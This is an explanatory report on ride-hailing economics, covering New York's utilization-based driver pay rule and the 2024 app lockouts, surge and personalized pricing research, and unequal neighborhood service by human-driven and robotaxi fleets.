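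Drivers would not normally get busier while waits got shorter unless other things had changed too. The city had capped the number of vehicles in August 2018, the state began charging a fee on Manhattan trips the day after the pay rule started, and the number of trips was still growing. The study describes its results as the combined effect of these changes. Two of its three researchers, Parrott and Reich, had backed the pay rule before the TLC adopted it.

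### The lockouts

The TLC had planned to give each company its own utilization rate after a year, but the pandemic interrupted that, and the rate stayed at 58% for everyone. In 2023 the TLC decided to keep dividing by 58% as long as the industry's actual utilization over a calendar year was at least 53%. If utilization fell below that, it would divide by the actual rate for the following year. The TLC had first proposed a threshold of 56% but lowered it to give companies less reason to lock drivers out of the apps, as they had in 2019.

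Under the trigger, a small drop in utilization could cause a large increase in the minimum. At 53% utilization, the minimum for the sample trip was $26.76 at 2023 rates. At 52.9%, it would have risen to about $29.34 the next year. The TLC later calculated that industry utilization was 53.3% from May 2023 to April 2024, just above the threshold.

A company can raise utilization by finding passengers for idle drivers or by locking idle drivers out of the app so that their waiting time isn't counted. Suppose drivers are logged in for 1,000 hours and carry passengers for 530 of them, a utilization of 53%. If the company locks drivers out for 60 of the idle hours, utilization rises to 530 out of 940, or 56%. Riders don't get cars any sooner, and many of the locked-out drivers are still in their cars, trying to log back in.

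Uber and Lyft locked drivers out in the summer of 2024, often in the middle of their shifts. Only the companies and the drivers could see the lockouts, so Bloomberg News asked drivers to send in screenshots. GIJN's *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies’ Labor Lockouts*, written by one of the journalists, reports that nearly 900 drivers sent more than 7,300 screenshots over three weeks. The screenshots showed lockouts at practically every hour of the day. Uber locked out 81 drivers during periods when it had guaranteed them access. More than 430 lockouts happened near places where fares were surging, and in nearly half of those cases the surge then increased.

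The participating drivers were volunteers and made up only about 1% of the city's total, so the screenshots can't establish how common lockouts were. But the lockouts near surges are hard to reconcile with the defense of an Uber spokesperson, who said the rule left the company a choice between "restricting access at times of low demand, or kicking drivers off Uber altogether". Uber had a point about the formula, because drivers chose their own hours and the company had few gentler ways to reduce them. It had also kept signing up new drivers for years, which the TLC blames for the surplus. Parrott and Reich had assumed in 2018 that the companies could not control how long each driver stayed on the app.

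On July 31, 2024, the city dropped a threat of new pay rules after the companies agreed to scale back the lockouts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber and Lyft Strike NYC Deal to Scale Back Driver Lockouts* (2024). Documented's *Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal* (2024) reported that the lockouts were still going on in early September. Uber stopped that month and Lyft some time later. Some drivers told reporters they had lost nearly half their income to the lockouts. The companies kept the lower pay rate, since the TLC was still dividing by 58% in the spring of 2025.

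### What the TLC changed

Under a rule that took effect in August 2025, the TLC no longer updates the utilization rate automatically and will change it only through a public rulemaking. Companies must give drivers 72 hours' notice before restricting their access on a given day, and must generally keep the app open to a driver for 16 hours after they log in. The fine is $500 for each violation.

The TLC also began to adjust for time and distance separately. It now divides the per-minute rate by 53.3%, the share of drivers' time spent with a passenger, and the per-mile rate by 68.5%, the share of their miles driven with a passenger. According to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates*, the minimum fell from $1.414 to $1.241 a mile and rose from $0.605 to $0.659 a minute. As a result, minimum pay rose for trips averaging less than about 19 miles an hour and fell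 for faster ones. It rose by about 32 cents for the sample trip of 7.5 miles in 30 minutes. For a 15-mile airport run in the same time, it fell by about 98 cents, even though the TLC had raised its estimate of drivers' costs per mile.

With the rate fixed, the companies have little reason to lock drivers out, but keeping drivers busier also doesn't lower the minimum pay they owe. Idle drivers again cost them almost nothing, at least until the TLC revises the rate. Uber welcomed the change and said it did not expect further lockouts, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. Uber was already limiting its supply of drivers with a waitlist.

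The average wait for a ride in New York City rose from 4.25 minutes in January 2024 to 4.8 a year later, according to the Taxi and Limousine Commission's (TLC) *February 2025 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2025), and to 5.4 by January 2026, according to its *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026). Trips had grown by 4.9% in a year while the number of licensed vehicles fell slightly, so fewer idle cars may be part of the reason. But under the square-root formula, the number of idle cars would have to fall by nearly 40% to explain the whole increase, so something else is probably contributing. One possibility is the shift of trips from Manhattan to the other boroughs. The TLC considers the latest figure normal for the years since 2018.

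### Time, miles or people

The choice of definition can reverse the ranking of fleets. In the invented zone, the largest fleet, with 100 idle cars, had the worst utilization by time, at 36%. If idle cars park instead of circling, the only empty miles are the drives to pickups. If all the cars also travel at the same speed, the largest fleet has the best utilization by miles, at 91%, compared with 83% for the fleet with 25 idle cars and 75% for the one with 9.

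Utilization by time matters most to whoever bears the cost of an idle hour. In New York that was the drivers, so the TLC had good reason to start with this measure. A time-based target encourages a small fleet, which makes riders wait longer. A parked car also counts as waste under such a target, even though it delays only people looking for a parking space.

A target based on miles is better for other road users, as long as the operator has somewhere to park. It discourages long drives to pickups. The hospital cleaner in the rainy-evening example was a 20-minute drive away and wanted a 15-minute ride, so more than half the driving would have been empty. Software that maximizes utilization by miles would turn that request down and take the office worker, whose pickup was two minutes away. It would also favor long rides, which spread the empty miles over more passenger miles. This would raise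 utilization even if the software got no better at placing cars.

A city could instead count passenger-miles, which Our World in Data (2025) calculates from California's filings by multiplying passengers by distance, so three people sharing a five-mile ride make 15. Dividing passenger-miles by all miles driven gives the average number of passengers in the car, including empty miles. Waymo averaged about 1.4 passengers per trip in Abdelhalim's data. With 53.6% of miles occupied, that comes to roughly 0.75 passengers per mile, compared with 1 for someone driving alone to work. This assumes that trip length doesn't vary with group size.

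This measure would reward shared rides, which most riders seem not to want. Shared rides in New York have fallen by about 95% since the pay rule began, even though its formula was supposed to encourage them. Koustas and colleagues found a similar decline in Chicago during 2019, so the rule may not be the cause. The measure would also favor families over people traveling alone. And software could raise its score by taking one passenger on a detour to collect another, because the extra distance counts as passenger-miles. Counting only the direct distance between each passenger's start and destination would remove that incentive.

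### With no driver to pay

New York's formula would not affect a robotaxi fleet, because it adjusts driver pay and robotaxis have no drivers. The operator would weigh the cost of an additional car against the fares that shorter waits bring in, and the benefit of an empty mile against the cost of electricity and wear. Neither calculation would include the delay to a bus stuck behind the car.

A regulator could set a utilization target for robotaxis directly, but a version of the lockout would still be possible. An operator could log an empty car as testing, charging or out of service, which would raise the fleet's reported utilization while the car stayed on the street. Counting every mile on public roads, whatever the car's official status, would prevent that. The regulator would also need to measure waiting times, because the operator could meet the target by refusing distant riders.

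How much traffic the empty miles add depends on how passengers would otherwise have traveled. Waymo's cars carry a passenger for 52.1% of their miles, so they drive about 1.9 miles for each mile with a passenger. If all the riders would have driven themselves by the same routes, the service nearly doubles the miles driven, though it avoids the driving they would have done to find parking. If they would have taken an Uber in a market like New York, where cars drive about 1.5 miles for each passenger mile, the increase is about 30%. Riders who would have taken a bus add nearly all of the 1.9 miles. The monthly totals don't show which group is largest. Abdelhalim warned that empty driving could become a problem as fleets grow, according to an MIT News summary of a Financial Times article.

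Cars could park for much of the time they now spend driving empty. A car that parks for the 18 minutes between trips adds no traffic, but it needs a space near the next rider, and in a busy district that space may be expensive or unavailable. Driving around uses a little electricity and adds a little wear. Where parking costs money and road space is free, software that minimizes the operator's costs will often keep the car moving, unless the city also charges for empty miles.

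## Does surge pricing serve riders or the operator?

Surge pricing raises the fare, which puts some riders off. If drivers get part of the increase, more of them come out to work. The operator also earns more on each ride, so many riders suspect that surge pricing exists only to make the operator more money.

Economists have mostly defended surge pricing, but their best evidence dates from 2017, when a surge still raised the driver's pay along with the rider's fare.

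### How cheap rides can slow a whole fleet

The main argument for surge pricing is that it keeps a fleet out of a wild goose chase. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, worked out the mechanism. With *L* cars, rides that last *t* minutes and pickups that take *T* minutes, the fleet can complete this many rides a minute:

$$S = \frac{L - I(T)}{t + T}$$

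*I(T)* is the number of idle cars needed to keep the average pickup at *T* minutes. Longer pickups raise both the top of the fraction, the number of busy cars, and the bottom, the time each ride takes up. Past a certain point, the increase in time per ride outweighs the increase in busy cars, and the fleet completes fewer rides.

The invented 25-square-mile zone shows how this works. With 97 cars, it can supply:

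| Average pickup | Idle cars | Rides per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 56 | 144 |
| 3 minutes | 25 | 240 |
| 4.7 minutes | 10 | 264 |
| 8.5 minutes | 3 | 240 |
| 15 minutes | 1 | 192 |

On a dry evening, 240 people an hour want a ride in a zone, and pickups take three minutes. When it rains, 320 people an hour want a ride at the normal fare. Some give up as pickups get longer, and 40% give up when a pickup takes 15 minutes. At any shorter pickup time, more people want a ride than the fleet can carry, so the idle cars run out and pickups keep getting longer. The zone settles at 15-minute pickups and 192 rides an hour, 48 fewer than when it was dry.

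Human drivers make this worse. Their earnings have just dropped by a fifth, and if 17 of them go home, pickup times rise to about 23 minutes and only 127 people an hour get a ride.

If the operator raises fares enough to deter 15% of riders and all 97 cars are working, pickup times fall to a little over three minutes and the fleet completes about 250 rides an hour, nearly 60 more than at the normal fare. Some riders are still worse off, mainly those who would rather have waited 15 minutes and paid less.

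Castillo and colleagues looked for this pattern in Uber's records from Manhattan between December 2016 and February 2017. For a given number of drivers, the number of trips first rose and then fell as pickups lengthened. When the system had too little slack, cancellations and unserved requests rose steeply. The economists then calculated that if Uber could charge only one price all week, it would have to set that price at about the 92nd percentile of the prices it would charge with surge, so riders at quiet times would pay far more than they do now. One of the three economists, Knoepfle, worked at Uber.

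An operator can also solve the problem without surge pricing by refusing to send cars beyond a certain distance, as Didi does, and letting the remaining riders wait in a queue. In their 2017 paper, Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl object that those riders wouldn't know how long they would wait, and report that product leaders at Uber didn't want to stop showing riders a car as soon as they booked. In the journal version, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (2025), they also accept that some changes to matching can prevent the problem.

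In the rainy zone, a limit that kept pickups to an average of 4.7 minutes would let the fleet complete about 264 rides an hour at the normal fare, slightly more than with surge pricing. It would turn away around 16 people an hour, more or less at random. But if each 10% increase in the fare puts off 5% of riders, the operator had to raise fares by 30% under surge pricing, and it takes in over a fifth more money than it would with the limit. The operator therefore has a reason to prefer surge pricing even where a limit would work as well for riders.

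### Who gained in Houston

The most careful estimate of who gains from surge pricing comes from Houston, where Uber was the only ride-hailing app in early 2017. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) used Uber's data to compare surge pricing with a uniform price that doesn't change with demand.

Castillo's 2020 draft uses data on about half a million trips in central Houston over three and a half weeks, including data on people who opened the app, saw the price and left. Uber's software rounded its surge multipliers, so riders in nearly identical conditions sometimes saw different prices. Comparing them shows how much the price itself affected their decisions. For longer-run responses, such as whether people open the app at all, Castillo used experiments by Uber and other researchers. Castillo then combined riders, drivers and dispatch in a model of the city and simulated it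 without surge pricing.

The 2025 results are shares of gross revenue. The draft's figures imply an average of about $12 a trip, which is enough to convert the shares roughly into cents.

| | Effect of surge pricing | On a $12 trip |
|---|---|---|
| Riders | +3.57% | +43 cents |
| Drivers | −0.98% | −12 cents |
| Uber's current profit | −0.50% | −6 cents |
| Total | +2.15% | +26 cents |

The riders' gain is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay, counting the value of their time, and what they did pay. Riders at every income level gained, partly from shorter pickups, which matter a great deal to someone trying to catch a flight, and partly because, without surge pricing, Uber would have needed a higher fare all day to avoid wild goose chases at busy times. Drivers lost because surge pricing lowered the average fare. Those who worked long hours lost the most, especially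 women. The South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* describes a study of drivers in Guangzhou and Shenzhen that similarly found surge pricing helped part-timers who could choose when to drive and hurt full-timers.

These effects are small, and their size depends on how Castillo built the model. In the 2020 draft, Castillo estimated the riders' gain at 5.25% and the drivers' loss at 1.81%. The amounts changed a lot between versions, though riders still gained and drivers still lost.

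The bigger question is whether the result applies to Uber today. In the draft, Castillo found that Uber's overall prices in Houston were well below the level that would have maximized its short-run profit, and almost exactly at the level that was best for riders. Riders weren't very sensitive to price, so Uber could have charged more and lost few of them. Castillo's explanation is that Uber was giving up profit to keep customers.

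A company that was no longer trying to win customers could raise its overall prices without changing its surge software. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) notes that Uber's profit from rides rose from almost $2.1 billion in 2019 to nearly $7.9 billion in 2025. It also cites figures from Gridwise, an app for drivers, showing that average Uber and Lyft fares rose by 9.6% in 2025 while drivers' hourly pay rose by 3.6%. These figures don't show how much of the change came from surge pricing, but they make it unsafe to assume that Uber still prices the way it did in Houston.

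### Fares that no longer set the driver's pay

When a driver gets a fixed percentage of each fare, both the driver and the operator earn more per trip during a surge. In Britain, Uber kept 20% and later 25% of each fare, which depended on the trip's distance and duration. In February 2023 it introduced what it calls dynamic pricing in London. Its software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, so a higher fare doesn't necessarily mean higher pay for the driver.

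Uber also stopped showing drivers what the passenger had paid, and it bars them from asking. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues at Oxford got the figures by using British data protection law, which lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that files these requests for drivers, and pooled the records of 258 volunteers, covering more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Uber's files had no trip number linking each fare to its payment, so the researchers matched the two by timestamp.

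Uber drivers' average hourly pay, including time spent waiting for requests, fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. These figures are adjusted for inflation and don't subtract drivers' costs. Hourly pay excluding waiting time, which is how Uber calculates it, fell only 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the drop therefore came from longer waits between trips, and drivers told the researchers that Uber had been signing up many new people. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

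Uber's mean share of the fare stayed at 25%, but its median share rose to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber tended to keep a larger percentage of more expensive fares, and drivers earned less per minute on those trips.

This weakens the argument that surge pricing brings out more drivers, because a driver has little reason to go to a busy area if the operator keeps the extra money. Binns and colleagues didn't examine surges separately, so Uber may still pass on more of the fare to drivers at those times.

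They also report that Uber's revenue per driver-hour on a trip, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. This comparison exaggerates the effect of dynamic pricing because the earlier period, January 2020 to February 2022, includes the pandemic and a year in which Uber still took 20%. Uber altered its records in February 2022, so there are no usable figures for its share in the year just before the change to dynamic pricing.

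The finding that pay became less predictable is weaker. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on one year's trips and tested how well it predicted pay in a later year. They scored it with R², where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative score is worse. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, when dynamic pricing arrived. They conclude that what drivers had learned about good times and places stopped being useful.

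But models trained on much older data did well. One trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on 2023 data, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 on 2024 data. If dynamic pricing had made the old patterns useless, those models should have failed too. Part of the collapse may come from the 2022 data, because Uber's records changed that year. A model trained on 2023 data also predicted 2024 well, at 0.89, so the new system seems to follow a pattern. A driver who can't see fares or pool records with others may still find that pattern hard to work out.

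The sample is a small part of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and drivers who go to an advocacy group for their data may be unhappier with Uber than most. The study has no comparison group, and Binns and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. The study is good evidence that Uber's share now varies widely from trip to trip and that these drivers earned less per hour, but weaker evidence that the new pricing caused the fall in pay.

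Before the study, an Uber spokesperson responded to media reports of cuts as high as 47% by saying that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that Uber's share had been stable for many years. The mean of 25% supports that, but complaints about individual trips can still be valid, since a driver who happens to get the expensive ones can do much worse than the mean. Uber began showing drivers a weekly average of its share around the end of 2024, but it still doesn't give the figure for each trip.

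Consumer Reports compared riders' and drivers' receipts from a small test in Portland, Oregon, and calculated that Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and 49.5% of each fare. Uber says its US share is around 20%, and Lyft says its own is well below 30%. Most of the gap comes from insurance costs, which the companies subtract before calculating their share.

### What is left when there are no drivers

An operator with a fixed number of robotaxis can put more of them on the road at rush hour only by delaying charging and cleaning. Surge pricing therefore has three possible benefits: it can ration rides, help move empty cars, and help pay for a bigger fleet.

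Rationing rides by raising fares or limiting pickup distance works just as well without drivers. In the rainy zone, the fare increase raised the number of rides from 192 to about 250 with the same 97 cars. But a robotaxi operator keeps the whole surge charge. If the normal fare is $20 and the surge adds $6, a driver on a 75% share would have received $4.50 of that $6.

Surge pricing does little to move cars, because the operator can send them. If its software predicts a rush at a stadium, it can send cars there beforehand without raising fares. High fares can still influence riders, who may walk two blocks or leave ten minutes later. They may also affect where empty cars wait. Dispatch software that learns the value of each place from past fares will rate an area more highly if fares there often surge, so cars would tend to wait where people pay more, unless engineers smooth the surges out,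 as Didi's did.

Surge pricing can also affect fleet size, though more slowly. An operator that needs 97 cars in the rain may need far fewer on a dry Tuesday, and the extra cars have to earn back their cost in a few busy hours. High fares in those hours make them worth buying, so a ban on surge pricing could leave riders with a smaller fleet.

An operator without competitors may earn more by keeping its fleet small. Suppose a 98th car could carry three more riders an hour in the rain, worth $78 at the surge fare of $26. To attract them, the operator has to lower the fare by about 40 cents for everyone, which costs it around $100 on the other 250 riders. It's better off without the car. A competing company would buy the car, because most of the $100 would come out of other companies' revenue. So the argument that surge fares lead to bigger fleets depends on competition, or on an operator that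 cares about more than short-term profit. Waymo may well be such an operator for now, since it is still trying to grow.

Waymo's fares rise when demand is high. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, collected quotes in San Francisco in the spring of 2025. A Waymo cost about $20 on average, an Uber about $16 and a Lyft about $14. At peak hours, a Waymo cost around $10 more than either. Waymo may charge more at those hours because it can't call in more cars, or because it has noticed that people will pay extra for a driverless ride. When Obi collected quotes again the following winter, the average gap had shrunk to around $2 with Uber and $4 with Lyft, mostly because those two had become more expensive. Waymo's average fare had barely changed. Tesla was much cheaper, at about $8, but its service was small and its waits were long. None of these averages shows what Waymo would charge if it had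 no competitors.

### Different fares for the same ride

A surge price applies to everyone in the area, while personalized pricing sets each rider's fare by what the company knows or infers about them. Critics often call this surveillance pricing. For example, a company could charge more to a rider who rarely checks a competing app.

In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers check prices on the same routes, generally within six minutes of each other. They saw at least two different prices on all 30 routes in the remote test. The median gap between the highest and lowest groups of prices was 42.4%. The magazine first reported 49.8% and corrected it after Uber found that a few volunteers had made entry errors.

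In one of the tighter comparisons, 37 volunteers in Atlanta recorded Lyft fares for the same five-mile ride at 8:26 p.m. Before discounts, some saw $12.92 or $12.94 and others saw $14.99. After discounts, the fares ranged from $2.28 to $14.99.

Uber and Lyft say they don't use personal data to set the base fare. Uber attributes the differences in quoted prices to prices that change every second and to small errors in a phone's location. It also argues that comparing the highest price with the lowest gives too much weight to outliers. Lyft says that dozens of people checking one route at once could have raised the price themselves. Experts who spoke to Consumer Reports doubted that so few people could do that in a large city.

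The volunteers weren't a representative sample, and Consumer Reports couldn't see how many drivers were nearby or how far away they were. Consumer Reports doesn't dispute the companies' statement that they don't personalize base fares. Its test shows that people got different prices for what looked like the same ride, but it doesn't explain why the base fares differed.

Both companies do admit to personalizing discounts. Uber says it may offer one to someone who hasn't used the app for a while, and that it doesn't use race, ethnicity, gender or disability to set fares or promotions. It makes little difference to riders whether the software personalizes the fare or the discount, since two people with the same $15 base fare pay different amounts if one gets 40% off based on past behavior. Nearly half the prices in the Consumer Reports test came with an advertised saving. In 12.4% of those cases,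 the "discounted" price was about what other people were paying without a discount. Uber says that a crossed-out price with a label such as "Fares lower than usual" compares the price with past fares and isn't meant as a discount.

Some of the more alarming claims come from patents. One Lyft patent describes a score for a person's willingness to pay more, and Uber patents describe using the angle at which someone holds the phone. A patent shows that a company thought of an idea and wanted to own it, but it isn't evidence that the app uses the idea.

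In a simulation of ride-hailing in Prague, riders lost much more from letting the platform set the price than from personalizing it. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) studied Liftago, a platform where drivers bid for each trip, and used riders' choices to simulate other ways of setting the price. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, a platform that set one uniform price would nearly triple its profit compared with the auction, while riders would lose a third of their benefit. Switching from the uniform price to personalized prices would raise the platform's profit by about another 8%. Drivers would also gain, because more rides would take place, but riders as a group would lose slightly. The platform could get much of the extra profit without personal data by basing the price on how long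 the driver will take to arrive, and riders would then gain.

### Who is asking, and what they can find out

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could obtain information that the companies haven't made public. On October 28, 2026, it ordered nine companies, including Uber and Lyft, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). The companies with gig workers must hand over the "inputs, tools and procedures" they use to adjust an individual's price or pay. If they don't respond, the agency can take them to federal court. The orders begin a study and aren't an accusation that any company has broken the law.

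On October 22 Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, demanded answers about surveillance pricing from ride-hailing and other companies, according to the committee Democrats' *Pallone Continues Inquiry into Surveillance Pricing Practices* (2026). Democrats are in the minority there and can't force the companies to reply. The Republican-led House Oversight Committee has its own investigation. After the Consumer Reports test, other House members wrote to the chief executives of Uber and Lyft and accused them of using personal data to overcharge passengers, according to Rep. Jayapal's office's *Monopoly Busters Caucus Co-Chairs Press Uber and Lyft*, but the test didn't establish that they had done so.

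On October 29, California's attorney general announced a $1.8 million settlement with Lyft over its failure to let people opt out, inside the app, of the sale of their personal information, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). The settlement doesn't concern fares. A separate agency, which enforces California's privacy law, has chosen transportation, delivery and other gig platforms for its first industry-wide audit, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Targets Gig Economy In Inaugural Audit*. That audit covers how the companies handle customers' and workers' personal information, so it might turn up evidence about pricing.

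Connecticut and Maryland banned some forms of personalized pricing in 2026. New York instead requires companies that set prices with an algorithm using personal data to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The law exempts location data that a ride service uses only to calculate a fare from the trip's distance and duration, so a plain metered fare needs no notice.

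Uber has started posting the notice in New York, according to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that supports a ban on the practice in California. The group also quotes Uber as saying it "did not consider anything beyond geographic factors and demand in setting prices." The notice and the statement could both be true if Uber posts the notice because of its personalized discounts, or as a precaution. Riders can't tell from the notice which data Uber used or whether the data raised or lowered the fare. To learn the effect on the fare, they would need to know what the same trip would have cost without the data.

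## Do these fleets serve some neighborhoods worse?

When two people in the same city open the same app at the same minute, one may get a car in four minutes while the other, two miles away, waits twelve, pays more for the same distance, or can't get a car at all. When these gaps follow neighborhood lines, critics call them redlining, after the American lenders who refused mortgages in districts marked in red on their maps. Service redlining means that certain neighborhoods get slower service, more expensive service or none, whether or not anyone intended it.

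Studies of ride-hailing with human drivers found that some drivers discriminated, but that the gap in service between Black riders and others was far smaller than with taxis. Much less is known about robotaxis. Nobody outside the companies appears to have published a comparison of robotaxi wait times across neighborhoods.

### How a neighborhood ends up with worse service

The most direct cause of unequal service is the service area. Human drivers can take trips to almost any address, so ride-hailing thins out gradually toward the edge of a region. Robotaxi service ends at a set boundary, so a household just outside it gets no service.

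Inside the zone, the location values that dispatch software learns can also lead to worse service in some districts. Trips that end in a low-value district score lower, so residents have a harder time getting home. If the same values guide where empty cars are sent, fewer cars wait in the district, and residents have a harder time leaving too. Robotaxis don't solve this problem and may make it worse. A human driver who lives in a low-value district can start work there regardless of the software's values, but a robotaxi starts from its depot.

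Sparse demand lengthens pickups even if the operator treats every request alike. Take two districts of five square miles each, served by human drivers or robotaxis, where one has 80 requests an hour and the other has 20. If the operator keeps the same number of idle cars per request in both, the quiet district has a quarter as many idle cars per square mile, and by the square-root approximation its pickups take twice as long. Equal waits would need five idle cars in each district. If an idle car costs the operator $10 an hour (an invented figure), those five cars add about 63 cents to the cost of each ride in the busy district and $2.50 in the quiet one.

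In both human-driven and robotaxi fleets, fares can keep people from riding even where cars are plentiful. A $16 ride takes a much bigger share of the hospital cleaner's wages than of a lawyer's, and both need a smartphone to order it. A district with few idle cars may also reach surge prices sooner.

Drivers can refuse people because of their race, their guide dog or where they want to go. Robotaxis remove this cause of worse service because they have no driver to refuse the ride.

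The last cause is a shortage of cars that can carry a person seated in a wheelchair. Most human drivers don't own one. A robotaxi operator could buy some, but removing the driver doesn't require it to.

### What studies of human drivers found

The cleanest test of drivers' own behavior is *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies* (Ge, Knittel and colleagues, 2020), which sent passengers on nearly 1,000 rides along set routes in Boston. For each ride, the passenger used an account with either an African American-sounding or a white-sounding name, chosen at random. Uber drivers, who saw the name only after accepting a ride, were twice as likely to cancel when it sounded African American.

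Lyft showed drivers the passenger's name before they accepted a ride, and the researchers found no effect on cancellations, as they had expected. A Lyft driver who didn't want a passenger could ignore the request, which wouldn't count as a cancellation. So the result is weak evidence that Lyft drivers were fairer.

The extra cancellations on Uber didn't make waits measurably longer, possibly because the effect on the average was small. Suppose cancellations rise from 5% to 10%, and each one adds four minutes to the rider's wait. The average wait would rise by only 12 seconds, which a study of 1,000 rides would probably miss, even though the riders whose drivers cancelled would wait four minutes longer.

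The same team's 2016 working paper also reported that Black passengers in Seattle waited as much as 35% longer. The journal article covers only Boston, so the Seattle figure deserves less weight.

Brown (2019) compared Uber and Lyft with taxis in Los Angeles by having 18 UCLA students take more than 1,700 rides. The students were men and women who were Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. The gap in service between Black and white riders was much larger for taxis than for the apps. Black riders were 73% more likely than white riders to have a taxi cancel on them, according to the abstract of Brown's dissertation, reprinted by the John Locke Foundation. Fortune (2018) reported that Black riders waited up to 15 minutes longer than white riders for a taxi, but no more than two minutes longer for an Uber or Lyft. Asian and Hispanic riders waited about as long as white riders for an Uber or Lyft.

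The 18 students were split into four groups averaging 4.5 people, so one unusually punctual or unlucky student could shift a group's result slightly. But a 15-minute gap is too large to be the result of one such student.

Brown also analyzed Lyft's own records of 6.3 million trips in Los Angeles in 2016, data that outsiders rarely get (METRO Magazine called Brown the first scholar in the country to see it). Those trips reached neighborhoods that were home to 99.8% of the county's residents, all but about 20,000 people. Lyft use was closely tied to how many households in a neighborhood owned cars, and Brown concluded that the service gave people rides in places where many lacked reliable access to a car. The 99.8% figure doesn't account for wait times, though, which can be long even in neighborhoods that Lyft reaches.

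The main study of fares, Pandey and Caliskan (2021), analyzed about 100 million rides from records that Chicago requires companies to publish. It found higher fares in neighborhoods with larger non-white populations and more poverty, but also in those with younger and better-educated residents. Age had the strongest association, at about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with roughly 0.3 each for race and poverty. It is hard to tell what the software was responding to, because young, educated neighborhoods often have nightlife and rush-hour demand, which would trigger surge pricing.

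Comparing fares per mile can also mislead. If a ride costs $3 plus $1.50 a mile, a two-mile trip comes to $3 a mile and a ten-mile trip to $1.80. A district where people mostly take short trips will therefore look overcharged, even if everyone pays by the same formula. The Chicago records also contain only completed trips, with no waiting times, so they can't show who was turned away.

All of these rides took place before the pandemic, and the companies' software and pricing have changed since. More recently, *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns* (Dang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used Chicago's records from 2018 to 2023 and found that drivers earned substantially more per hour on trips downtown and at the airports than on trips in outlying areas, and that the gap was widening.

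The records don't identify drivers, so the researchers reconstructed the working days of hypothetical drivers by linking trips that began within 15 minutes and one mile of the previous trip's end, up to eight hours or 25 trips. They then sorted these drivers into groups. In a week of August 2023, one group concentrated on the South Side made as little as $12.74 an hour. No such group appeared in the same week of 2019.

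That number is a rough estimate because it comes from hypothetical workdays and assumes a 15-minute wait before every trip, everywhere. If drivers on the South Side wait longer than drivers downtown, the true gap is bigger. The $12.74 is also what passengers paid, before Uber or Lyft took a share. If the company kept 29.3%, the share Uber reported keeping worldwide in mid-2023, the driver would get about $9.

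Still, the finding helps explain why drivers might avoid a place without considering who lives there. It also suggests that removing the driver won't solve the problem. A robotaxi operator working the same streets at the same fares would earn the same poor return, and its software would learn to avoid the area.

### Who is inside a robotaxi's service area

In California, the operator proposes where its cars will run, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether they can run there safely. California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) staff then check the company's passenger safety plan, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), which approved Waymo's expansion in August. As described there, neither agency's review includes a comparison of the people inside the area with the people left out.

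Local governments have little say in whether robotaxis come to them. When San Diego's transit agency protested that cities and counties should help decide, CPUC staff replied that they could rule only on the safety plan and that local control was a general policy question for a separate commission rulemaking.

Waymo's approved territory covers roughly 40,000 square miles and 25 million residents, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, or about five in eight Californians. The zone where the app offers rides is much smaller, so the approved map greatly overstates how much of California Waymo serves.

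Operators explain their zones mainly by safety, and Waymo describes a framework of several methods for checking that its cars are ready. Safety is a real constraint, as the trouble with freeway construction zones showed. The other usual explanation is demand, and Waymo has some evidence of it. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before Waymo began opening to the public there. But a waiting list is a poor guide to which neighborhoods want the service, because people are more likely to join if they have heard of the company and expect it to come to their street.

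It has also become harder to use safety to explain why Waymo serves some neighborhoods before others. The DMV has approved its cars to drive in parts of 18 counties, including on rural roads, over rail crossings, and in rain and fog. The DMV later barred them from freeways, but that doesn't explain why some ordinary city streets open before others. Within the approved territory, the order in which neighborhoods get service depends on Waymo's testing, its depot locations, its fleet size, and where it expects to make money. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor matters.

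Two companies can also choose very different service areas in the same city. Juurikas (2026) noted in *Robotaxi Report #4* that when Tesla started in Houston in April 2026, its zone of about 25 square miles was in a completely different part of town from Waymo's. In Dallas, Tesla began around Highland Park, one of the richest towns in Texas. Tesla had only about two cars in each city then, so its choices may not mean much. But if safety and demand determined the zones, the two in Houston should have been more alike.

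Anyone could find out who lives inside these zones by laying a service map over census data. Surprisingly, there seems to be no up-to-date, independent count across Waymo's cities. Uber's comparison covered only San Francisco and Oakland, and the gap may have narrowed since Waymo enlarged its Bay Area zone in October.

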